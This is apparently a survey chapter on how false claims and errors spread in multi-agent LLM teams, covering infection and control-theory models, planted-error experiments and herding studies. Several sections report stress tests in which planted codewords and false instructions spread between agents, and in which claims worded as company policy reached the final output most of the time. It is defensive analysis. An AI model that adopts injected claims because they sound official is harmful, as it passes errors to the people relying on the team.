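For the fully connected team, the growth factor is 1 − 0.025 + 0.37 × 4, or about 2.46. If one of the five agents starts with a false claim, initial coverage is 20 per cent. Under the full equation, average coverage rises to 49 per cent after one round, 78 per cent after two and 92 per cent after three. Growth slows only because fewer agents are left who don't already hold the claim.

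Making agents recover faster can't bring the growth factor below 1 here. Even at the maximum, δ = 1, where every agent drops the claim after one round, the growth factor is 0.37 × 4 = 1.48. By the time an agent drops the claim, others have picked it up and can pass it back. In the full equation, coverage settles at about 23 per cent, though in a team this small the claim could still die out by chance.

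This team therefore needs fewer links or a lower β. β would have to be below 0.25 if δ were 1, and below 0.00625, or one adoption in 160 exposures, at the fitted δ of 0.025. If each agent read only one other, in a ring, the spectral radius would fall to 1, and a recovery rate δ above 0.37 would be enough if β stayed the same. But β would probably rise, since it was 0.92 in the chain.

β can fall a long way. When Xie and colleagues added a layer that traces claims and blocks unsupported ones, the fitted β dropped from 0.42 to 0.07 in one team and from 0.26 to 0.05 in another. Both teams were still slightly above the growth threshold, but the claim spread so slowly that most agents finished the task without it. For a short task, slow growth may be good enough. A deployment that runs for months needs to be below the threshold.

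### What near-zero recovery means

At δ = 0.025, an agent that has repeated the codeword has a 97.5 per cent chance of repeating it in the next round. Even if no other agent passed it back to them, half the infected agents would still be repeating it after 27 rounds.

This sounds alarming, but the codeword experiment was almost bound to find it. The codeword contradicts nothing, so no agent has a reason to reject it. And if all five agents had the codeword before the last round, the researchers counted them as infected for the rest of the run, so any later recovery could not appear in the data. (The values 0.005 and 0.025 also fall between the points of the search grid that the paper describes, so the third decimal place deserves little trust.)

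The recovery rate was low for credible errors as well as for meaningless codewords. Xie and colleagues fitted the same model to runs with planted false instructions worded to sound credible, and found δ between 0 and 0.02. The fit was looser, with the model's curves typically missing the observed coverage by about 17 percentage points, compared with 3 to 7 for the codewords.

Ordinary factual mistakes, by contrast, are often corrected or weakened as they pass between agents. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had chains of two or three agents answer questions on ten topics, including DNA and black holes, with each later agent revising the previous one's answers. They tracked individual claims from one agent to the next. In 54.6 per cent of these steps, the next agent corrected or weakened a false claim, and in 7.3 per cent it made one worse. Another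 15.2 per cent were deletions or overcorrections, which may explain why factual accuracy in the three-agent chains fell from 0.789 to 0.769 even as the hallucination score fell from 0.42 to 0.27. In the infection model, most of these corrections count as failed adoptions rather than recoveries, because the claim meets a new agent at every step.

A codeword therefore overestimates how far mistakes will spread when a model can recognise them from its own knowledge. The estimate may be about right for the searcher's misread sales figure, which no model can check from its own knowledge. Unless an agent opens the source, 105,000 units looks as plausible as 10,500.

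### A reproduction number for false claims

Epidemiologists often summarise an outbreak by its reproduction number, the average number of people whom one infected person infects. Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, defines a similar number for false claims. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that agent i adopts a claim from agent j. Add up each agent's row of these probabilities and take the average over all N agents:

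R = (1/N) ΣᵢΣⱼ Pᵢⱼ

These probabilities differ from link to link, unlike β. In Jamshidi's formula, adoption is more likely if the sender is confident or has an influential position, and less likely if the two agents' answers disagree.

For the five agents who all read one another, every row contains four entries of 0.37, so R is 1.48, the same as βρ. The two measures agree because all the agents have equally many links. In a star of five agents with an adoption probability of 0.6 per link, R is 8 × 0.6 / 5 = 0.96, which suggests that the claim will die out. The spectral radius of the same matrix is 1.2, which means the claim will spread. R is lower because it averages the central agent, which has four links, with four workers that have one link each.

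The critical value of R is 1 because Jamshidi's model has no separate recovery rate. Agents rebuild their context from their neighbours' latest outputs in every round, which corresponds to δ = 1. Xie and colleagues also define a ratio, βρ/δ, which counts adoptions over the whole time an agent holds the claim. For the five-agent team, this ratio is about 59, while the per-round value is 1.48. Two such numbers are comparable only if they follow the same definition. Xie and colleagues advise against relying on their ratio when δ is close to zero.

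Jamshidi tested groups of six agents, built on three different models, on 1,317 factual questions over five rounds, and deliberately corrupted some agents or claims. R was 0.86 in a ring, 1.13 when every agent read every other, and 1.21 in a network with a few highly connected hubs. R also rose with group size, from 0.89 with three agents to 1.31 with twelve. A defence that checked facts, reduced trust in unreliable agents and sometimes switched them off lowered R from 1.08 to 0.81 in the standard six-agent group. When Jamshidi randomly altered 30 per cent of the fact-checker's verdicts, R rose back to 1.07.

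These values are better for ranking layouts than for deciding whether one is safe. In the undefended ring, R was below 1, yet the rate of false claims rose by 18 per cent between the first round and the last. Agents may have been producing new false claims, which R does not measure, faster than the old ones died out. The paper also gives two values for groups without an attack, 0.34 in one table and 0.04 in another.

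### How β depends on the model and the wording

Two deployments with the same map can have very different values of β. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a test of how well its models notice a liar. A listener agent makes 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it cannot see. It depends on overlapping reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lies at a fixed rate. Nobody tells the listener that a source might be unreliable, but it can work this out because the false reports eventually contradict honest ones.

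Anthropic compared the models with a simple rule that averages all the reports and another that ignores the liar once two other scouts have contradicted it. As the liar lied more often, Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85 per cent accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to as low as 62 per cent. Newer models generally did better. The test measures decision quality and doesn't give a value for β, but the scouts followed scripts, so the differences must come from what each listener did with their reports.

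Jamshidi's experiments show a similar effect on whole groups. Six copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a reproduction number of 0.92, six of Qwen3.8-Max had 1.01 and six of GPT-5.3 had 1.22. Changing the model was enough to move the group across the threshold of 1.

Models differ in this way partly because some look things up before relying on them. In one test by He and colleagues, an airline's booking tool reported that it had changed a reservation when it had not. This link runs from a tool to a single agent, but the question is still whether the agent adopts the error. DeepSeek-V4-Pro relied on the false report in all 30 runs and never saw the unchanged reservation. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra relied on it in all 25 of its runs. In all 29 of its runs, GPT-5.6 Luna, from the same family, saw the unchanged reservation before using the information, and it relied on the false report in only one.

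A model's general ability does not reliably predict whether an error will spread. The largest of the three models that Yu and colleagues tested was the most accurate in every layout, but its teams still lost 21 to 33 percentage points in accuracy when the shared input contained an error.

The wording of an error can matter as much as the model. When Xie and colleagues stated false claims bluntly, the claims rarely reached the final output, although in one setting they did 47 per cent of the time. When the claims were presented as company policy, they succeeded 85 to 100 per cent of the time with five of the six software kits. A careful tester would therefore plant the same error in several wordings, including the official-sounding tone the agents use with each other.

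Agents differ so much that a single β for a whole team is crude. Yu and colleagues measured each agent's response to errors separately, then combined the responses along the team's links to rank the test conditions by how strongly errors affected the final output. These rankings had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.85 with the measured ones, compared with 0.36 to 0.58 for a direct statistical fit from the planted error to the final output. The method was only slightly better than the direct fit at predicting the size of the effect, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.26. It is therefore more useful for deciding where to put a check than for estimating how much damage an error will do.

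A designer should not make β as low as possible, because true claims spread over the same links. Anthropic also gave groups of four agents a choice between two options. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, and the facts that pointed to the right one were split among the agents. Groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, and groups of the other models only 17 to 36 per cent, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. The agents either kept the decisive facts to themselves or failed to convince the rest. A fair test would therefore also give one agent a true and important fact and count how many others adopt it.

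### What a planted error cannot reveal

A high adoption count does not show why the agents adopted the error. In the airline test, He and colleagues found that agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs. The agent had seen the contradicting reservation before it first used the false information in only 17 of those 101 runs. It saw the reservation afterwards in 27 and never saw it in 57. Most of the agents therefore had no contradicting evidence when they adopted the error, but a tester who looked only at the total might conclude that they ignore evidence. An agent that never sees the record needs a step that fetches it, while an agent that sees the record and ignores it may need replacing. When the researchers removed a cue that prompted agents to reread the reservation, adoption in a matched comparison rose from 76 of 115 runs to all 115.

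Planting a single error also doesn't show how natural failures combine. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs back to their causes. The error typically passed through five recorded steps before the first visible symptom, and in 26 runs a second, unrelated fault also contributed. In a related set of failures, invented facts typically surfaced after five steps and misread observations after eight or nine. A test that stops after three rounds may therefore end before the damage shows.

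Planting an error in one agent also does not reveal a blind spot that several agents share, like that of the bank's five fraud detectors. Giving all the agents the same difficult input would be a better test, but the tester would have to guess which inputs they find difficult.

A count of zero is also weak evidence when the test is small. If 20 exposures produce no adoptions, β could still be as high as 0.14 at the 95 per cent confidence level. Showing that the fully connected team's β was below its threshold of 0.00625 would take about 480 exposures without an adoption. That result would apply only to the models, wording and type of error tested. Xie and colleagues also describe their growth criterion as a heuristic for early analysis, not a guarantee for a deployment.

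## Where the calculations fail for AI systems

The ecological and infection models both show whether a disturbance grows as it passes through a deployment's links. They leave out new errors that agents make while working, and they treat each agent as following a fixed rule with fixed strength. The calculations are useful for comparing designs and finding dangerous loops, but a result on the safe side of the threshold does not show that a deployment is safe.

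### The chain that should have been safest

Parks and Alharthi (2026), in *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, tested whether a team's errors can be predicted from its layout before the team runs. They gave copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, a 12-step bookkeeping task. At each step, the agents received a record containing a number, a letter and a level, and updated all three by fixed rules. For example, they multiplied the number by 1.25 if the letter was A or by 0.75 if it was B, then made further adjustments. The agents kept no memory between steps, so errors could travel only through the record.

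In the chain, a single agent did each step and handed the record on. In the star, four agents did each step separately and a judge produced one record from their proposals. In the mesh, four agents made proposals, read each other's, revised their own and voted. Each layout ran 100 times.

Parks and Alharthi put each layout's links into a matrix and added up the influence along paths of every length, multiplying it by 0.9 for each extra step. They predicted that errors would grow more in layouts with a larger spectral radius. The chain, which has no loops, had the smallest spectral radius but made the largest errors.

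| Layout | Spectral radius | Cumulative error | Condition number | Shift in the final number when the input changed by 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1 | 2,094 | 9.95 | 238 |
| Mesh | 10 | 1,241 | 13.00 | 247 |
| Star | 10 | 1,184 | 28.61 | 444 |

Cumulative error is the gap between the team's number and the correct one, added up over the 12 steps and averaged over the trials.

### Drift needs no loop

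Parks and Alharthi attribute the result to drift, the build-up of small new errors that nothing removes. If each agent adds an independent error of typical size σ, the errors partly cancel, so the typical total after t steps is σ√t, or about 3.5σ after 12 steps. The matrix of links does not include these new errors, so drift cannot be detected from its eigenvalues.

All three layouts pass the record through 12 steps, so all three drift, but the star and mesh should add less error at each step. Averaging k independent errors of typical size σ gives an error of typical size σ/√k, so four agents should halve the drift. The chain's cumulative error was 1.77 times the star's and 1.69 times the mesh's, less than the predicted factor of 2.

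Drift and growth can appear in one equation. *Limited Reasoning Space* (2026) models a chain of reasoning in which each step multiplies the existing error and adds new noise. If ρ is the gain from one step to the next, the variance of the error after N steps is roughly

ρ²ᴺ × (starting variance) + σ² × (1 + ρ² + ρ⁴ + … + ρ²ᴺ⁻²)

With a gain of ρ = 0.9 and 12 steps, only 8 per cent of the starting variance is left, but fresh noise has added 4.8σ². With ρ = 1, the starting variance is unchanged and the noise adds 12σ². With ρ = 1.1, the starting variance is almost ten times as large and the noise adds 42σ². Drift therefore levels off but doesn't vanish when the gain is below 1. In the bookkeeping chain the gain is probably near 1, because each agent passes on the record it received, but the gain can't be determined from the map of who reads whom.

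The drift explanation probably fits the experiment less well than the ratios suggest. It assumes that no step enlarges an existing error, but the rule for letter A enlarges errors by a quarter. An error that stayed on that branch would be 11.6 times its original size by the twelfth agent, again without any loop. The errors were also too large to come from small slips in arithmetic. Once the correct number falls below about 120, the rules keep it there, but the chain's average error was about 175 per step. Agents that followed the wrong branch could produce errors of that size.

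The star and mesh also did more than average the proposals. Their instructions told the judge and the revising agents to review the proposals critically and recalculate if they saw errors. Some of the advantage over the chain may therefore have come from checking, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of averaging.

### When agents make the same mistakes

Averaging helps less when errors are correlated, as they may be when agents share a model. If r is the correlation between any two agents' errors, the average of k agents reduces drift by a factor of

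√(k / [1 + (k − 1)r])

With four agents, this factor is 2 when r = 0, about 1.35 when r = 0.4, and 1 when r = 1. At r = 0.4, extra agents soon add little, and the factor never exceeds 1.58 however many take part. Parks and Alharthi infer from the star's results that r was at most about 0.06, but their formula gives 0.09 for the star and 0.13 for the mesh.

Errors can also repeat from step to step. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) notes that a confused agent tends to stay confused. If every agent adds the same error in the same direction, the total after 12 steps is 12 times one error, compared with about 3.5 times for independent errors. Averaging the outputs of agents with the same bias doesn't reduce this error.

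Averaging also doesn't protect against a wrong input that all the agents receive. When the researchers changed the input number by 15, the star's final number moved almost twice as far as the chain's. The condition number, which is the ratio of the most to the least that a matrix can stretch its input, ranked the three layouts correctly here. Parks and Alharthi recommend calculating it first.

That recommendation rests on little evidence. Three layouts fall into the right order by chance one time in six, and the chain and mesh were nearly tied, at 238 and 247 with standard deviations of almost 200. The study covers one small model and one task, and Parks and Alharthi say that three ranks have essentially no statistical power. The comparison was also uneven, since the chain made one model call per step, the star five and the mesh eight.

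### One-way teams in the infection model

The infection model fails in a similar way. Every one-way pipeline passes its test, because ρ is 0 without loops. For the five-agent chain that Xie and colleagues tested, the growth factor is 0.995, which implies a slow decline, but the codeword reached nearly every agent.

The calculation correctly predicts the long-run outcome. Nobody passes the codeword back to the first agent, so once that agent drops it, the codeword will eventually disappear from the whole chain. But with δ = 0.005, the first agent would take 200 rounds on average to drop it, and the experiment lasted only five rounds.

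For a one-way team, a better measure is the expected number of agents an error reaches. If each agent has one chance to pass the codeword on, with probability β = 0.92, that number is 1 + 0.92 + 0.92² + 0.92³ + 0.92⁴, or 4.26 of the five agents. The designer needs to account for new errors separately, because every agent in the chain can start one.

Even where loops exist, the threshold can be a poor yes-or-no test. Xie and colleagues fitted the model to two teams, each with no defence and then with their claim-blocking layer at two strengths. The margin βρ − δ was positive in all six cases, but the final share of agents holding the claim ranged from 4 to 80 per cent. The size of the margin was more informative. At margins of 0.65 and 0.68, the final shares were 80 and 76 per cent, while at margins between 0.07 and 0.15 they were 4 to 18 per cent.

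### Two models of the same reviewer

The ecological model represents checking as a negative link, while the infection model includes it in the recovery rate, δ. The two models can lead to opposite recommendations about the same reviewer.

Suppose a writer sends drafts to a reviewer, who sends comments back. In the ecological model, the two agents form a negative loop, which resists growth. The infection model's map records only that each agent reads the other, so adding the reviewer raises the spectral radius from 0 to 1. Unless the tester measures a lower infection rate β or a higher recovery rate δ with the reviewer present, the model counts the reviewer only as another agent to infect. A strict reviewer can also overcorrect in the ecological model but not in the infection model, which has no negative links.

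Fitting the infection model to data does not reliably show how a safeguard works. Xie and colleagues designed their claim-blocking layer partly to speed up recovery, but the fitted recovery rate, δ, fell to 0 in both teams, from 0.08 in one and 0.10 in the other. The whole benefit appeared as a lower transmission rate, β. Perhaps so few agents adopted the claim that there was little recovery to measure.

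The infection model works better for claims that an agent either holds or doesn't, such as whether a product exists, and a negative link works better for quantities that can be too high or too low, such as a draft's length. If a reviewer handles both, the designer should run both calculations and treat any difference between the results as a reason to test the team directly.

### Assumptions that transfer badly

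A stability calculation needs an equilibrium, a state the system returns to. A team writing a report has no fixed equilibrium, because the draft is supposed to change. The tester can instead compare a disturbed run with an undisturbed one, but must allow for ordinary variation between runs. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) describes contaminated agents as if they were drawn towards a bad equilibrium, but offers this only as an intuition because, it says, researchers have no access to a deployed model's true state space or to the rule by which its state changes.

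Gains also vary. According to *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, prompt design determines whether a loop settles, so editing a reviewer's instructions can make earlier measurements obsolete. Gains may also change within a run. Xie and colleagues argue that errors become harder to correct as other work builds on them. They found an average of 1.0 polluted rounds when they intervened at step 2 and 3.9 at step 6. But waiting longer leaves more time for pollution, so these figures do not show how much harder correction became.

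The least realistic assumption may be that disturbances are small. In the bookkeeping task, numbers of 70 or more get the letter B and smaller numbers get A. Records of 69.99 and 70.01 are almost the same, but one agent multiplies by 1.25 and the other by 0.75, so the results are about 35 apart before the other adjustments. Language-model agents can fail just as abruptly. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that accuracy per step never recovered after a first error, and that 21 per cent of runs included output that the software could not read as a valid action.

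*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how such an error can persist. Later steps reuse a wrong ID or a table with a missing filter. The agent patches the visible symptoms without revisiting its assumptions, so the result can be wrong even if it is consistent throughout.

An average gain can hide this kind of failure. If nine errors in ten vanish and the tenth grows fivefold, the average gain is 0.5, which looks safe. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, reports that runs either go well or fail badly, and that researchers cannot yet reliably predict which will fail.

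A single number also captures meaning poorly. *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Fan, Tan and colleagues, 2026) measures distortion partly by the distance between numerical representations of two texts. The sentences "The meeting is on Monday at 3PM" and "Monday at 3PM is when we'll meet" were 0.35 apart on that measure, although they state the same fact. The yes-or-no count that Xie and colleagues use can err in the opposite direction, by missing an agent that has only partly absorbed a false premise.

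Finally, the calculations are based on agents that don't notice they are in a loop. The booksellers' programs would have kept multiplying their prices indefinitely, but a language model that has received the same objection four times might give in, ask a person or try another method. This could stop a runaway loop, but it could also turn a checking link into a reinforcing one if the reviewer gives in and approves the error. Measurements from the first few rounds would not show which will happen.

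### What control theory can guarantee

Control engineers have guarantees for coupled systems whose gains they know. *Stabilization Learning* (2026) restates one, the small-gain theorem, for two connected systems that each respond to a bounded disturbance with a bounded deviation. Roughly, if the gain around the loop is below 1 for disturbances of every size, the combined system's deviation is also bounded when the disturbance is. The theorem uses only the size of each gain, so a checking loop's negative sign does not help it meet this condition.

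*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) models an agent that can change its own settings, strategy, workflow and goals while it controls something else. In its main theorem, the rate at which the system returns to normal must exceed the combined destabilising effects of adapting, revising goals, delay, switching strategies and reorganising the workflow. In one simulation, the return rate was 0.609 and the destabilising effects were 0.120 for adaptation, 0.075 for delay and 0.197 for switching. That left a margin of 0.217, and the system settled. With faster adaptation, longer delays and more frequent switching, these effects rose to 5.271 and the system diverged, although each of its two strategies was stable alone.

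These simulations used small linear systems, not language models. Eslami and Yu also acknowledge that the theory covers a single agent in a feedback loop. In a team, different agents might control the adaptation, the delays and the switching, so none of them could verify that the total stayed within the limit. The theory also does not account for misunderstandings of language, and its bounds may be hard to establish for a language model.

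Engineers can avoid some of these problems by keeping the language model away from the fast controls. In the survey *Large Language Models in the Loop*, Du and Chan (2026) recommend using the model as a slow supervisor that adjusts targets and limits, while a conventional controller with proven stability runs the machine. The model's errors then act as disturbances to the controller. If these errors are bounded in probability, the system should stay within a range that depends on their size and on the time between the model's decisions. Du and Chan call this "a design template, not a theorem" and identify the lack of formal stability proofs as the field's central open problem. The template is of little use to a report-writing team, which has no proven controller underneath it.

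Fan and colleagues prove that when a single agent makes a series of tool calls, its total distortion deviates from the expected value by an amount that grows only as the square root of the number of calls. They conclude that this rules out exponential failure, but their total could never grow exponentially, because each call can add at most 1 to it. The proof also assumes that the influence of an early response fades, whereas in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* the agents never recovered from a first error. Experiments with three small open models matched the predicted pattern. Fan and colleagues suggest returning the agent to reliable data about every nine steps.

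*Bilevel Coordinated Reflection* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee for several agents. An orchestrator divides a task among workers whose pieces affect each other only weakly. If each worker changes its piece only when the change improves that piece by more than a set margin, the team stops making changes after a finite number of steps. The margin is at most 2 × (the largest number of other pieces that any piece interacts with) × (the largest effect of one interaction). For example, if each piece interacts with at most three others and each interaction has an effect of at most 0.05, the margin is at most 0.3. The theorem does not guarantee that the team's final answer is correct.

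Chen and colleagues also model agents that write lessons into a shared memory. If each update removes a fraction γ of the remaining error and adds a fresh amount ν, the error settles at ν/γ. For example, if the worst possible error is 1 and each update removes 20 per cent of the error and adds 0.05, the error settles at 0.25. More updates of the same kind won't lower it further, and it returns to 0.25 after a disturbance.

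Screening the lessons can help, but only if the checker has the right information. Chen and colleagues imagine two situations that produce identical text, where a lesson that helps in one does harm in the other. A checker that reads only the text must treat both situations alike, so it cannot reduce the error in both, however capable it is. A checker that can observe the real outcome can reduce the error to zero in both. The searcher's misread sales figure is such a case, because only the chart can show whether the figure is right. A text-only checker can still work when the text contains everything needed to verify it, as a complete mathematical proof does.

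## Testing whether agents follow each other

Herding means following others' choices instead of one's own judgement. A tester can look for it by running the same agents twice, first with each agent choosing without seeing the others' choices, then with earlier choices visible. If the results differ by more than chance would allow, the agents are responding to each other.

The second version needs several parallel copies. Suppose 100 agents choose between two equally good suppliers and split about 50–50 when each decides alone. If they follow each other, one copy might end 90–10 for the first supplier and another 90–10 for the second, only because different agents happened to choose first. Either result alone would look like a strong preference.

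### Thirteen models and 48 songs

The song experiment by Hashemi and colleagues is a test of this kind with 168,480 agents. It adapts Music Lab, a 2006 study in which Salganik, Dodds and Watts let people browse unfamiliar songs in separate online "worlds". Most of these worlds showed how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song.

For the AI version, the researchers generated 48 new songs that the models were unlikely to know from training, and supplied only the titles and lyrics. Each agent had a persona with an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres. It picked four titles, read their lyrics and said whether it would recommend each song.

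For each of 13 models, 1,440 agents chose songs alone in one independent world, and another 11,520 worked in 16 influence worlds of 720 agents each. In the influence worlds, each recommendation raised the song's displayed count before the next agent's turn. The researchers call the influence weak in the eight worlds that listed songs in random order and strong in the eight that listed the most recommended songs first. Counts started at zero in every world, and agents could not message each other.

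A song's share is its fraction of all recommendations in its world. Divergence compares the shares in an influence world, p, with those in the independent world, q:

D = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

(The researchers first add half a recommendation to every song's count, because a song with no recommendations in the independent world could otherwise make the result infinite.) Unpredictability is the difference in a song's share between two influence worlds, averaged over all 28 pairs of worlds and all 48 songs.

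A population can have high divergence and zero unpredictability. In the supplier example, a 90–10 split has a divergence of about 0.37, using natural logarithms. If eight copies all ended 90–10 for the same supplier, unpredictability would be 0. If four favored each supplier, divergence would be the same, but unpredictability would be about 0.46.

To measure self-correction, the researchers split each influence world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half and compared each half's ranking of the songs with the independent ranking. A world is correcting itself if the later half matches better.

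### How far the agents strayed

All 13 populations chose differently under both weak and strong influence than they did independently. On average, they diverged about nine times as far as humans did under weak influence and four times as far under strong influence. Models that reason before answering stayed closer to the human level, while the others diverged 2.4 times as far as they did under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. Under strong influence, GPT-5 nearly matched the human level, and Google's small Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far as humans.

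Two worlds differed by 2.4 percentage points per song under strong influence, compared with about 0.3 points between two random halves of a population when agents chose alone. The average song's share is only 2.1 per cent, so the result in one world was a poor predictor of the result in another. Reasoning models were on average slightly more unpredictable than people, and the other models were more than twice as unpredictable as people.

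The researchers also compared the first 30 agents in each influence world with all later agents. Early and late agents run on the same model and have similar preferences, so a high correlation between them means little unless it exceeds the correlation with the independent world. The table gives both correlations for some of the populations under strong influence, along with each model's score on a general capability index.

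| Population | Capability score | Correlation with independent choices | Correlation with first 30 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | – | 0.557 | 0.723 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning | 48 | 0.779 | 0.858 |
| GPT-5, reasoning | 35 | 0.815 | 0.889 |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 19 | 0.633 | 0.844 |
| GPT-5 nano, reasoning | 19 | 0.389 | 0.963 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24 | 0.674 | 0.872 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 21 | 0.317 | 0.876 |
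| Gemma 3 4B | 1 | 0.118 | 0.998 |

In the Gemma worlds, the choices of the first 30 agents determined almost the entire outcome. More capable models generally herded less, with a correlation of −0.85 between capability score and divergence under strong influence. The effects of capability and reasoning are hard to separate because the reasoning models had an average capability score of 32, compared with 11 for the others. Where the two groups' scores overlap, the evidence is mixed. DeepSeek-R1 stayed much closer to its own preferences than DeepSeek-V3.1, which has a similar score but did not reason. But GPT-5 nano strayed further than Claude Haiku 4.5, even though only GPT-5 nano used reasoning.

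People corrected themselves in 15 of 16 influence worlds. Their rank correlation with the independent choices rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence. In the AI populations, the correlation rose in some cases and fell in others, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero. That average probably combines populations that stayed stuck on an arbitrary favourite with populations that had little to correct because they had barely strayed from the independent choices. GPT-5 is closer to the second case than Gemma is. The worlds ended after 720 agents, so the populations might still have corrected themselves later.

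When the researchers made the eight non-reasoning models' outputs less random by lowering the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 0.7, mean divergence under strong influence rose slightly, from 1.62 to 1.75. Letting agents read 12 songs instead of four cut the mean across all 13 models from 1.19 to 0.75. Sorting the list by popularity increased divergence in 12 of the 13 models. A designer whose agents pick from a shared list can therefore reduce herding by shuffling the list and having each agent examine more candidates. Hiding the counts would presumably remove this route to herding altogether.

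### What the songs leave out

The comparison with people is loose. Music Lab's participants listened to recordings, decided how many to sample, and downloaded songs instead of recommending them. People also favoured songs near the top of a list even when the order was random, while most of the models did not. Some of the human herding under strong influence may therefore have come from starting at the top of the list, in which case the experiment understates how much more the models herd. Hashemi and colleagues say a matched experiment with people would be needed to settle this.

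There is also no correct way to rank songs. The independent ranking is only what the same model picks when it works alone, so departing from it is not an error. Where answers can be right or wrong, following peers may help or harm. Hashemi and colleagues cite Qu and colleagues, who found that wrong agreement among peers hurt models' performance more than correct agreement improved it. They also cite Hussain and Nielbo, who tested 23 models and found that measures to make a model resist wrong peers generally made it less receptive to right ones.

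Each population used a single model, and its agents saw only numbers. Letting agents exchange arguments might weaken or strengthen herding. In the group discussions in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the majority could sway the decision even when the moderator initially disagreed.

### Herding in a search for one target

*The Cost of Consensus* (Farr, Cruickshank and colleagues, 2026) simulates a search problem that has a right answer. Four agents, which are simple programs rather than language models, have 200 steps to reach one target on a grid of 2,500 cells. Each agent keeps an estimate of the probability that the target is in each cell, sees only the 25 cells around it and moves towards the cell it rates most likely.

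The researchers compared four rules for communication. The table shows how often the search succeeded when at least two agents had to reach the target and when all four had to. The last column gives the share of failed searches in the two-agent version in which the agents' beliefs had nearly converged.

| What each agent sends | Success, two must arrive | Success, all four must arrive | Failures with near-agreement |
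|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 2% | – |
| Its best guess, every step | 39% | 39% | 96% |
| Its five likeliest cells, every step | 64% | 61% | 99% |
| Its five likeliest cells, only when its uncertainty has changed enough | 73% | 70% | 6% |

Constantly sharing the five most likely cells made the team far more successful, but it also changed how the team failed. Agents give more weight to messages from confident senders. If one agent starts to favour an empty cell, its messages raise the others' estimates for that cell, their confidence grows, and their messages then strengthen the first agent's belief. The agents treat the same evidence as new at every step. Almost every failed search ended in agreement, so a monitor that tracked only agreement could not have told these failures from successes.

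Under the rule that allows messages only after a change, agents sent about 19 messages per search instead of 1,537. When these teams failed, their agents usually disagreed, which a monitor can detect. Near-agreement was somewhat more common, at 17 per cent of failures, when all four agents had to arrive.

In a version where three agents had to arrive, a very sensitive trigger cut the number of messages from about 1,605 to 51, but the agents still agreed in 63 per cent of failures and success did not improve. Minimising herding may also mean fewer successes. The trigger setting with the least herding had a success rate of 69.5 per cent, while a stricter one had 75.5 per cent with about twice as much herding.

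These agents combine messages by a fixed formula, but a language model might discount a claim it has already received from the same source. The simulation shows how repetition can produce false consensus, but not how often language models would reach it.

### Larger groups can reach different conclusions

A test with ten agents may not predict what 1,000 will do. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studies groups of two to many thousands of agents playing a naming game. At each turn, two random agents each pick one of two words. Each gains 100 points if the words match and loses 50 if they differ. Agents remember only their last five encounters. The rules don't require the whole group to agree, but most groups settle on one word.

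Because running thousands of live models would be expensive, the researchers extracted each model's word probabilities for all 1,365 possible states of an agent's memory and used them to simulate the agents. The simulations closely matched direct runs with the models.

In groups of 24, interaction could strengthen or reverse a preference that single agents already had, or create one where they were neutral. When choosing between "her" and "his", single agents of all four models had nearly the same leaning, but groups of Qwen and Phi converged on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama converged on "his".

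The outcome also depended on the size of the group. Given the words "White" and "African", groups of GPT-4o agents settled on "African" in 60 per cent of runs with three agents, 72 per cent with ten, 98 per cent with 100 and practically always with 1,000. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", and this preference reversed only in groups of six or more. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

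In a small group, a few chance matches early on can lead everyone to settle on either word. In a large group the chance effects average out, and a slight shared tendency toward one word decides the outcome every time. Larger groups are therefore more predictable, but their choices are no closer to what single agents prefer. Someone who ran a large group repeatedly without testing single agents might mistake the consistent result for the model's own preference.

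Flint and colleagues also used eigenvalues to work out which outcomes are stable in an infinitely large group. In most cases, either agreement on the favoured word is the only stable outcome, or agreement on either word is stable but the group's starting point leads it to the favoured one. When Llama agents choose between "less" and "more", agreement on either word is unstable, and large groups stay mixed.

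The song worlds probably remained unpredictable with 720 agents because the agents acted one after another, so the first few set the counts for everyone else, however many came later. In the naming game, all the agents start without a history and meet in random pairs, so an early accident in one part of a large group can offset an accident in another. If this explanation is right, a deployment that collects many independent choices before displaying any of them should depend less on who goes first.

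The naming game is also limited because all the agents in a group run on the same model, any agent can meet any other, and the words have no context. Groups that mix models might behave differently.

### Acting alike without following

Agents can also make the same choice without any of them following another. In one of Anthropic's August 2026 experiments, 30 agents built on one model started work on a game at the same moment, and 18 of them named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop". In another, a fiction workshop with no set subject, several agents across several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

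Agreement alone cannot separate likeness from following, but the basic test can.

| Explanation | Agents working alone | Agents who see each other's choices | Parallel copies of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents are alike | Mostly agree | Agree about as much | Reach the same outcome |
| They follow early choices | Disagree | Agree much more | Reach different outcomes |
| They amplify a slight shared preference | Lean one way | Agree much more | Reach the same outcome |

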